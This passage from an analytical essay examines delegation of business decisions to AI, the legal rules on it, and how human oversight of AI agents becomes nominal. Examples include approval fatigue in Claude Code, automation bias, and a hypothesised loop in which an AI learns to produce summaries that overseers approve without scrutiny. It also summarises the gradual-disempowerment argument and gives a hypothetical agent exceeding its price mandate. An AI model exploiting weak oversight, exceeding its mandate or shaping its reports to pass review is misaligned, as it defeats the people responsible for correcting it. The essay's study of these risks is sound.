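He and colleagues derived this over-delegation from their model but did not observe it, because participants could not delegate anything. GPT-4o also knew nothing about its user, whereas a company would give its agent a mandate. Newer models may match average human choices better, but people may keep projecting their own tastes onto them, since directors with different tastes can't all be right about what the same model would choose.

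The experiment weakens the explanation based on unwritten goals. If people tend to assume that AI would fill the gaps as they would, worry about those gaps is probably not their main reason for holding back. They may instead doubt its competence, or want to make the decision themselves even if AI would make the same one. Reluctance may then be protecting some companies from an assumption they don't realise is false. If a company loses its reluctance but keeps the assumption, it could go from delegating too little to too much.

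### Trading and pricing as precedents

Financial firms have delegated most trading to algorithms, even though the stakes can be high and rivals respond within moments. Traders' high pay and status did not prevent this. But the goal was easy to state, and a firm could see within hours whether a method made money. Trading therefore fits the explanations based on feedback and goals better than those based on status or general aversion.

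Algorithmic trading also shows that people can tolerate very costly errors. In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Knight nearly collapsed and a rival soon bought it, but the industry kept trading by algorithm. A firm that returned to human traders for fast trades would have lost those trades to faster competitors.

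Airlines have used software to adjust fares for decades, and many online shops change prices without anyone approving each one. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. Apparently, the first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one reached nearly $24 million before someone stepped in. The error cost almost nothing because nobody bought the book and the sellers could correct the price at once. A signed supplier contract with the same mistake would be much harder to undo.

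In both industries, companies delegated individual trades and prices but mostly kept the decisions about which markets to enter and how much capital to risk. These precedents suggest that companies will delegate routine supplier contracts next, particularly if they sign hundreds of them. The precedents are much weaker evidence about a decision like whether to enter Brazil, which a company can't split into many small decisions with quick results.

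### What better AI would change

A company could tell sooner if an AI system were much better than its managers. If the system made the right choice 90% of the time and managers still did so 60% of the time, the company would need about 30 decisions from each to detect the difference, down from 350. At 100 contracts a year, collecting those decisions would take about seven months. Other reasons for withholding authority depend less on accuracy.

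| Explanation | What better AI could change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse feedback | A large advantage shows up in fewer cases | A market entry still takes years to judge |
| Goals that are hard to write down | AI could show directors what each goal implies | Directors still have to settle their disagreements |
| Aversion and control | People would see fewer mistakes | Many people would still want some say |
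| Blame | Managers would have fewer failures to explain | A rare failure could still end a career |
| Status and enjoyment | Little | The threat to executives' jobs could grow |
| Unready data and processes | AI could make sense of messier records | Nobody has recorded some of the knowledge |

Blame is the least predictable of these. When AI's failure rate falls from 20% to 10% in the earlier example, the manager keeps the decision for herself only if a failure with AI harms her more than three times as much as a failure of her own. That harm depends on what other managers do. Once most purchasing managers use AI agents, a board might blame one who did not.

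### Competition as a reason to delegate

Executives who want to keep control of strategy might still have to give it up to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI gets better and faster at decisions about investment and supply chains, companies that insist on close human oversight will fall behind and eventually be displaced by competitors that do not. Investors would favour companies that can copy a capable AI system instead of training people for years. Companies would also stop developing human skills that they expect to automate, so few people could take the work back once it was delegated.

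The argument for letting AI make strategic decisions depends on AI making better decisions than people overall, or decisions good enough that their speed and low cost outweigh the mistakes. This is already true of many financial trades, but evidence from simulated companies does not yet show that it is true of running a business.

How fast this happens also depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose companies that delegate strategy have 5% of a market and grow by 10% a year, while the rest grow by 7%. The first group would take about 106 years to reach half the market. If it grew by 30% a year, it would take about 15. Companies can copy a successful rival long before it drives them out, but first they have to see that delegation caused the success. In strategy, the sparse feedback that makes boards hesitate also makes their rivals' results hard to interpret.

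In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that speeds up delegation but not the feedback that slows it. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and resist, and he cites the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. For a company, resistance could come from employees who strike or customers who leave. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that companies profiting from AI would make resistance harder by using their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička offers historical analogies, not an estimate of how often resistance succeeds, so his objection makes the outcome less certain but doesn't show that the lag will last.

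One mechanism he describes could speed up delegation. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. If the kettle company's directors believe their rivals let AI plan their expansion, they may do the same to keep up, and the rivals may be acting on the same belief about them.

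## What the law allows and who is liable

Directors can delegate to AI only the decisions that the law permits, which might explain why AI has so little authority over strategy and large negotiations. The rules cover who may hold office in a company, whether a deal that software makes is binding, and when a person must take part in a decision about an individual. They differ between countries, but they generally restrict AI far more when a company dismisses a worker than when it enters a new market.

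### Software in the boardroom

Suppose the kettle company is a Delaware corporation, as many large American companies are. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, each director must be a natural person, meaning a human being. The board acts by a majority vote of the directors at a meeting, so an AI system's vote would not count. The board can give most of its powers to a committee, but only directors may sit on it. The company's charter can also assign the board's powers to another "person or persons", but software is neither a human being nor a legal entity, so it does not qualify.

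British law is looser, since the *Companies Act 2006* requires a company to have only one human director. Other legal persons, including companies, can hold the remaining seats. Software cannot be a director in Britain either, but it could make the decisions of a company that is a director. In 2015, Parliament added section 156A to the Act, which would generally require every director to be human. The section was not yet in force and had no confirmed start date, according to *Directors disqualification and corporate directors*, a note from around 2024 by the law firm Gateley.

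Some scholars want companies to have more freedom in choosing directors than Delaware allows. Stephen Bainbridge argued on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2017) that Delaware's rule prevents companies from trying out service firms as board members, or even as the whole board. He was not writing about software, but such a firm could use AI for much of a director's work, and shareholders could still sue the firm.

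Publicity about AI board members often blurs these distinctions. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board, but the human members treated it as an observer, the same status as International Holding Company's system. Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in 2025 and announced that its system, SKAI, would have a vote. A government can make special rules for a fund it owns, so this case is weak evidence of what a private company could do.

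### What directors owe the company

Directors are fiduciaries, which the textbook publisher Lumen Learning describes as people who hold power for someone else's benefit. In Delaware, their duty of care mainly concerns how they reach a decision. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interests. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* traces this rule to the board's power to manage the company. If the board carefully discusses a launch in Brazil and the launch fails, the directors are not liable just because they were wrong.

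Directors can be liable for a decision they hardly discussed. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement or seeing a valuation study. A board that approved an AI system's plan for Brazil without asking where the sales forecast came from might face the same criticism. However, Delaware soon changed its law to let companies limit directors' liability for such breaches, as Wolters Kluwer's *Delaware's Business Entity Laws* (2017) recounts. Directors of companies that have done so rarely pay damages for carelessness alone.

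Directors also have a duty of oversight between meetings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. If the kettle company's agents signed all its supplier contracts, its board would need some way to learn of serious problems. A charter can't waive liability for breaching this duty, but shareholders have to show bad faith, which is difficult.

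British directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, so they may take AI's advice but not simply obey it. They may delegate work, but they must supervise it. After hidden losses by the trader Nick Leeson destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English court disqualified three of its executives from serving as directors for failing to supervise his work properly. Britain also imposes duties on some "shadow directors", people whose instructions a board usually follows. If a board usually follows software, no one takes on these duties, because software isn't a person, and the directors remain responsible even though they have given up real authority.

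### Relying on advice from AI

The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. They may also rely on an outside expert if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's "professional or expert competence" and the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

This wording protects directors more clearly when an officer presents the AI's output to them. If the finance director uses AI to forecast sales in Brazil, checks the result and presents it in her own report, the other directors are relying on an officer. A director who consults a chatbot directly probably lacks the same protection, because a chatbot is not a person with professional competence. Delaware's courts do not seem to have ruled on this. Even without the protection, that director would not automatically be liable, since shareholders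 would still have to overcome the business judgment rule. The uncertainty gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend AI as support, but it does not bar directors from following AI advice.

### Contracts that no person has read

A contract can bind a company even if nobody there knew about it. The main American rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide, reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under the West Virginia Code's version of the act, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed to. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

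The reasoning is that a company shows its intention to make contracts by programming a machine and putting it to use. If the kettle company's agent and the supplier's agent agree on a price overnight, neither company can get out of the deal just because its managers were asleep. Section 14 removes only that objection. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether a mistake makes the contract void. A separate federal law has a similar rule that also covers New York.

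The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting (UN Information Service, 2024), a template that has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes what the software does to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result does not by itself change this. The guide treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality, and it avoids the word "decision" to describe what they do. The Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade also covers automated contracting, according to CILJ, a Cambridge law journal.

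*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is probably the best-known case about a company's responsibility for its software. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out such late applications, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal in British Columbia said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument.

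Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. He won because the airline had carelessly given him misleading information, not because the chatbot had made a contract. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts. It supports the broad principle that a company is responsible for its software, but not the claim that every promise a chatbot makes is enforceable.

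### An agent that exceeds its mandate

The kettle company told its agent to pay no more than 4.40 dollars for each heating element. Suppose the agent signs a three-year contract for 270,000 elements at 4.70 dollars each. The company could have bought them elsewhere for 4.60, so it loses 27,000 dollars.

If the supplier did not know about the limit, the contract probably binds the company. A human buyer who exceeded a private limit would normally bind the company too, because it had presented her as having authority to sign. Software has no such authority, but attributing its actions to the company leads to much the same result. A price of 4.70 is high but not absurd, so the supplier had no reason to suspect an error.

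If the agent instead misplaced the decimal point and agreed to 47 dollars, the total would be almost 12.7 million. Courts in many countries can undo a contract if one side made a serious mistake and the other side knew or should have known. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL text is an optional rule to the same effect. It bars the supplier from relying on the agent's action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Both conditions seem to be met at 47 dollars, but at 4.70 the second almost certainly is not.

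The outcome is less certain if the supplier also uses software and none of its staff saw the price. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose knowledge should count, but left the question to judges. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and upheld automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. The programmer had set an extreme price as a precaution, but had not known that the other side's system would fail and accept it. A company therefore cannot count on a court to cancel a contract that its software made at an absurd price.

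Telling the supplier about the limits in advance is safer. The company would not want to reveal its maximum price, but it could state that no contract over 100,000 dollars takes effect until the purchasing manager signs. A supplier who ignored that would have a weak claim. The manager also has to act quickly once she finds the mistake. If she accepts deliveries for two months without objecting, a court may conclude that the company has approved the contract.

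A company that has to honour a bad contract may try to recover its loss from the software vendor. The UNCITRAL text leaves such claims to other law, and vendors commonly cap their liability in their contracts with customers. If the cap is a year's fees of 12,000 dollars, the kettle company can recover at most that much of its 27,000-dollar loss. New EU rules on defective products cover software, but only individuals can claim compensation under them, so the company could not.

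### Decisions about individuals

The law is much stricter when AI decides about individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refusing a loan and dismissing an employee would normally qualify.

A company may still automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law permits it with suitable safeguards. When the company relies on necessity or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. So Article 22 sometimes requires human involvement only after the automated decision, and only if the affected person asks for it. Britain has since replaced its version of the rule with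 a looser one that permits most automated decisions if the company offers similar safeguards.

Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the software recommends. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score nearly always led to refusal. The EU court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real authority as well as formal authority.

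Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate job applicants, influence promotions and dismissals, or assess creditworthiness, but not systems for choosing markets or acquisitions.

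Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each result, except in some uses of biometric identification. The Act's duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

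California has gone further on dismissals. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Unions sponsored the bill, while the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Before it became law, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described it in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) as the first of its kind in the United States.

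The law also applies when an employer relies primarily on software. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), from July 2027 a person must corroborate the software's result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews. If software recommends dismissing a worker at the kettle factory for low output, but the records show that her machine was broken for three days, the company cannot use the recommendation. If the evidence does support a dismissal, the company must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result.

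Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

### Whether the law explains the lag

Companies tend to delegate more to AI where the rules requiring human involvement are stricter, so those rules probably do not explain why companies keep strategy from AI.

| Decision | Must a person take part? | Who answers for the result? |
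|---|---|---|
| Dismissing one worker | Yes in California from July 2027, if software is the main basis; generally yes in the EU | The employer |
| Refusing a loan | Generally yes in the EU, though sometimes only on request | The lender, and possibly the credit agency |
| Signing a supplier contract | Usually no | The company |
| Entering Brazil | No specific rule, but the board must direct the business | The company, and directors who breach their duties |
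| Merging with another company | Yes in Delaware, where the board and usually the stockholders must approve | The company, and directors who breach their duties |

Lenders have automated much of their work on credit even though Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions about individuals. Companies mostly leave decisions about market entry to people, although no comparable rule requires this. Legislators probably wrote rules about credit and dismissal because companies were already automating these decisions, so the rules may still have slowed automation. But the lack of such rules for strategy has clearly not been enough to make companies delegate strategic decisions to AI.

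Contract law doesn't explain the pattern in negotiations either. Section 14 applies in the same way to an order for boxes and a three-year supply contract. UNCITRAL notes that when it drafted its text, companies used automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions, but the text isn't limited to those.

The law comes closest to explaining why people still make the decision in the case of mergers. In Delaware, a board committee cannot approve a merger that must go to the stockholders, so the full board has to act. But directors may let AI find the target, value it and draft the offer if they inform themselves properly before they vote. On the ten-level scale of automation, the law blocks level 6 for the merger itself and leaves most of the work below that level open to AI. For Brazil, the board could approve a budget and let executives choose the cities, prices and retailers.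 Courts have not settled how much of the executives' part the board could give to software.

Fear of liability might make directors cautious about using AI, even where no rule requires a human to make the decision. In Delaware this is a weak explanation for their caution, at least for honest mistakes, because the business judgment rule and limits on damages protect them. Blame may matter more to directors than the law, since a failed AI plan can cost them their reputations without any lawsuit.

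### Deciding and answering for the result

The law can require a company to have a person make a decision, or it can let software decide and hold the company responsible for the result. California does the first when it requires someone to corroborate a dismissal. Article 10 of the UNCITRAL text supports the second, since a company cannot excuse a breach of the law merely because it used an automated system.

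The two duties affect delegation differently. Suppose an agent that negotiates supplier contracts saves the kettle company 60,000 dollars a year, but its mistakes cost 20,000. If the company only has to answer for the mistakes, it gains 40,000 dollars and has good reason to use the agent. If a law also required a manager to review every contract, and the reviews cost 50,000 dollars a year and prevented half of the losses, the gain would disappear. It is unclear whether reviews would catch that many mistakes, and requiring them by law would not ensure that they do.

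There is a case for treating individuals such as loan applicants and workers differently from suppliers and shareholders. A loan applicant usually cannot choose how the bank assesses her, and a worker has little say in the software that rates her output. Suppliers have more control because they can negotiate terms about who may sign, as do shareholders, who can vote directors out or sell their shares.

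If an AI system recommends closing a whole factory, two new California laws might apply, but neither gives the workers a right to have a person make the decision. Senate Bill 951 requires employers to include details in existing layoff notices when automation is the main reason for the job losses. Senate Bill 947 might apply if software picked which workers to dismiss.

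## How human oversight becomes nominal

Human oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but rarely changes a wrong decision. California can require an employer to have someone check the software's result before dismissing a worker, but no law can guarantee that the check changes anything. Few companies intend this outcome. More often, a reviewer starts out in control and gradually loses it through changes that each seem sensible at the time.

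### From decision to signature

Suppose the purchasing manager at the kettle company has to approve every supplier contract that an AI agent negotiates. In the first month she studies each one and rejects several. Two years later she can still refuse any contract, but in practice the agent decides.

At first, the agent changes only what the buyer sees. She used to call suppliers and draw up her own list, but now the agent sends her three offers and recommends one. The recommendation influences her through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. On her own, she might have considered $4.25 a fair price for a heating element. If she sees $4.40 first, she may settle on $4.35 and believe that this was her own judgment.

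The number of contracts then rises from 100 to 2,000 a year, because the agent makes it worthwhile to negotiate small ones that nobody bothered with before. If she has 400 hours a year for reviews, her time for each contract falls from four hours to twelve minutes. That is enough to read the agent's summary but not to ring a supplier.

Most contracts are fine, so approval becomes a habit. If 2% are bad and a careful manager catches half of those, she approves 99% of all contracts, while a manager who reads nothing approves 100%. Their director could hardly tell the two apart from their approval rates, and a careful manager may not notice when she starts approving contracts without reading them.

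Meanwhile, because she no longer negotiates, she loses her sense of what a part should cost and which suppliers exaggerate. A successor hired only to approve contracts may never develop it.

By this time, rejecting a recommendation has become harder for the reviewer than approving it. Approving takes one click, while rejecting means delaying production and explaining in writing why she knows better than a system that is usually right. She would need evidence, which she no longer has time to collect. If she is right, she gets little credit, because nobody sees the loss the company avoided.

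She is worse placed than the overloaded principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, because what she knows shrinks every year.

### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

Automation bias can mislead even a reviewer with plenty of time. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when the manager misses a supplier's looming bankruptcy because the agent did not flag it. In an error of commission, she follows bad advice, for example by signing at 47 dollars instead of 4.70.

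Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people follow a chatbot's wrong answers. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as a multiplication, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

Participants in their three experiments solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a kettle and its lid cost 44 dollars together, and the kettle costs 40 dollars more than the lid. Many people would say the lid costs 4 dollars, but it costs 2. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

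In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. Those without one solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

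The 80% figure overstates the harm because many of the people who "surrendered" would have made the same mistake alone. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the effect of the bad advice.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only thirty seconds per puzzle. The evidence was mixed on whether this made them follow wrong advice more often, but it did make them worse at replacing it with the right answer. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer corrected it 20% of the time and swapped it for another wrong answer 7% of the time. Under time pressure, they corrected it 6% of the time and swapped it for another wrong answer 14% of the time. Similarly, a purchasing manager with twelve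 minutes may sense that a contract is bad but be unable to say what a good one would look like.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. So even with money at stake and immediate feedback, they still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers.

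These puzzles were brief and little was at stake, and a chatbot that is wrong half the time is a poor model of a good purchasing agent. An experienced manager also knows more about her suppliers than a participant knows about puzzles. But anyone could check the price of the lid with simple arithmetic, and there is no such check for most of what an AI system might recommend about Brazil.

### Clicking through permission requests

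Software developers have produced the largest record of people approving an agent's actions. For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

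The company therefore paid for a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more requests. The commands were recognisable, since Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of them.

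The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what, and they had no project of their own to protect. A developer whose own files were at risk might look more closely. The decline over a session may also be partly due to who reached the fiftieth request, since people who approve without reading probably get there sooner. And Anthropic published the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated checks. Even so, the true catch rate could be much higher than the reported 13.6% and the review would still be ineffective.

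Many users had stopped approving each step. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

### The irony of automation

Concern about the loss of skill predates AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants where computers had taken over most control and operators watched for faults. Designers automated the work because they considered people unreliable, yet relied on them to step in when the automation failed.

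Stepping in is difficult because the operator has to diagnose the fault, which requires knowledge of the process, and then stabilise the plant by hand. Automation takes over the easy work that kept operators in practice and leaves them to handle the emergencies. Bainbridge notes that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may act like a beginner.

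As an AI agent improves, the person overseeing it gets less practice at catching its mistakes. Suppose a purchasing manager reads 100 contracts a year. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one contract out of 50, she gets two chances a year, on average, to practise catching one. If it makes a serious mistake in one out of 1,000, she gets one chance every ten years.

People who only monitor can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it implies, even if they keep their skills. Even a skilled negotiator who takes over on the ninth day of talks, because the supplier has just asked for exclusivity, doesn't know what the agent has already conceded or why. The log may contain all of this, but she may not have time to find it before the supplier expects an answer.

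### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. The paper reviews evidence and argues for a position, and the review is the more reliable part.

In studies the review collects from several fields, experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Chatbot users mistook fluent writing and citations for accuracy. Other studies report weaker critical thinking or lost skill after sustained use of AI.

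Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the drop. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced how much mathematics students retained, while calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not. It attributes this difference to the older tools leaving the reasoning to the student.

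Such findings support the claim that people lose the skills they need for oversight when they stop doing the underlying task. Mitchell and colleagues also conclude that the way companies now build and deploy agents makes effective oversight harder, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". The last claim is broader than the evidence supports. Most of the studies concern people who used AI to do their work, not people whose job was to supervise it. Mitchell and colleagues treat the two together because an agent's user often has both roles, but this is less true of a director who only reviews plans than of a developer. The studies also don't show that overseeing is itself harmful, since someone who stopped negotiating to do unrelated work would presumably get worse at negotiating too.

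The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signs of users' approval. A tired reviewer approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the system learns to write more of them, which makes the next review even shallower. Mitchell and colleagues do not report a case of this. A single company would find the loop hard to detect, because the contracts would seem to be getting easier to approve.

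They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise a step in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. They do not expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, because someone still has to read them and an explanation can itself anchor the reader's judgement.

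### Stepping in only when necessary

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that approving every step may never have been good oversight, and that experienced users may be right to abandon it. It uses data on how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is a stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and intervening when it matters.

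That is plausible, and it resembles how a good manager treats a trusted employee. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws a less favourable conclusion from the same data, that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The rate per turn may also overstate how closely they supervise, because their turns could contain more actions.

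Claude itself classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. Nobody has measured what share of the agent's serious mistakes these users catch, which would determine whether their oversight is nominal.

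People were also involved less often in harder work. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, they had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones.

To intervene when necessary, someone must notice the need while they can still change the outcome. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, considers it necessary to monitor an agent in real time, audit its actions afterwards, and steer it beforehand by setting its task, limits and permissions. It finds limitations in all three practices. With a three-year supplier contract, an audit happens after signing, and steering works only if the manager foresees what could go wrong. Software developers, by contrast, can usually undo a change. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it studied were irreversible.

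### Oversight as a justification

If reviewers often fail, a rule that requires them could do more harm than having no rule. Green argues this about governments. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of public algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to carry out that oversight. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their flaws.

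Suppose an agency wants to use software that often misjudges who is entitled to a benefit. Critics object, and the agency promises that an official will check every decision. This seems to answer the objection, so the agency buys the software. The official then misses most of the errors, and the promise of oversight has given everyone a false sense of security. When the harm becomes public, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed, even though that person had the least control over the system.

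Whether an oversight policy causes harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. If the agency would have dropped the software, the policy caused the harm. If it would have used the software anyway, even a weak check may be better than none, unless the reviewer adds more errors than she removes. Green's survey of policies cannot show which case is more common. The same doubt applies to a board that lets an AI agent sign contracts because "a person approves every one".

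### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, but court judgments and the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) make it one of the best-documented cases of failed oversight.

The amount people could claim depended on their income in each fortnight. Software compared the income they had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply details, the software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

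Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned 1,000 dollars in each of those fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, the software calculates a debt of 450 dollars per fortnight, or 5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

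Before Robodebt, officials investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for records. The scheme left most of this work to the recipients. They had the right to object, but the early letters gave them 21 days and left out the scheme's helpline number. The letters often concerned wages from years before, so someone who had thrown away old payslips could not easily prove the software wrong.

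Officials and lawyers had better information. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases, told the head of her department in 2017 that it was pursuing people for money they did not owe. That same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, explained in several decisions why an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal these decisions, but it kept using averages to claim debts. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public, so other recipients could not learn from them.

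In November 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Automation bias explains only part of this. Several people saw the error and described it correctly, but none of them could stop the scheme. The people who could stop it had reasons not to listen, including the savings the government had already promised in its budget.

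### Bulk review at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna employed doctors to review claims, but whether they did so is disputed. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which the company considers a test or procedure justified. When it was not, a company doctor signed the refusal to pay. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

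The doctors had the authority and training to object, but former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. They therefore had no information that could have led them to disagree. Patients could appeal and had the strongest reason to, but they knew only what was in the letter. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5% of them to appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of 300,000 refusals would stand without further review.

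Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it covered routine, low-cost procedures and sped up payment to doctors. Cigna also said that PxDx denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment, but a patient might still have to pay the bill.

Policyholders sued in a federal court in California, arguing among other things that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. Judges assume the allegations are true at that stage, so the ruling does not confirm the 1.2-second figure. The figure also does not show how many refusals were wrong, since a good list could produce correct refusals however fast someone signs them. But if the figure is right, the doctors can hardly have improved on the list.

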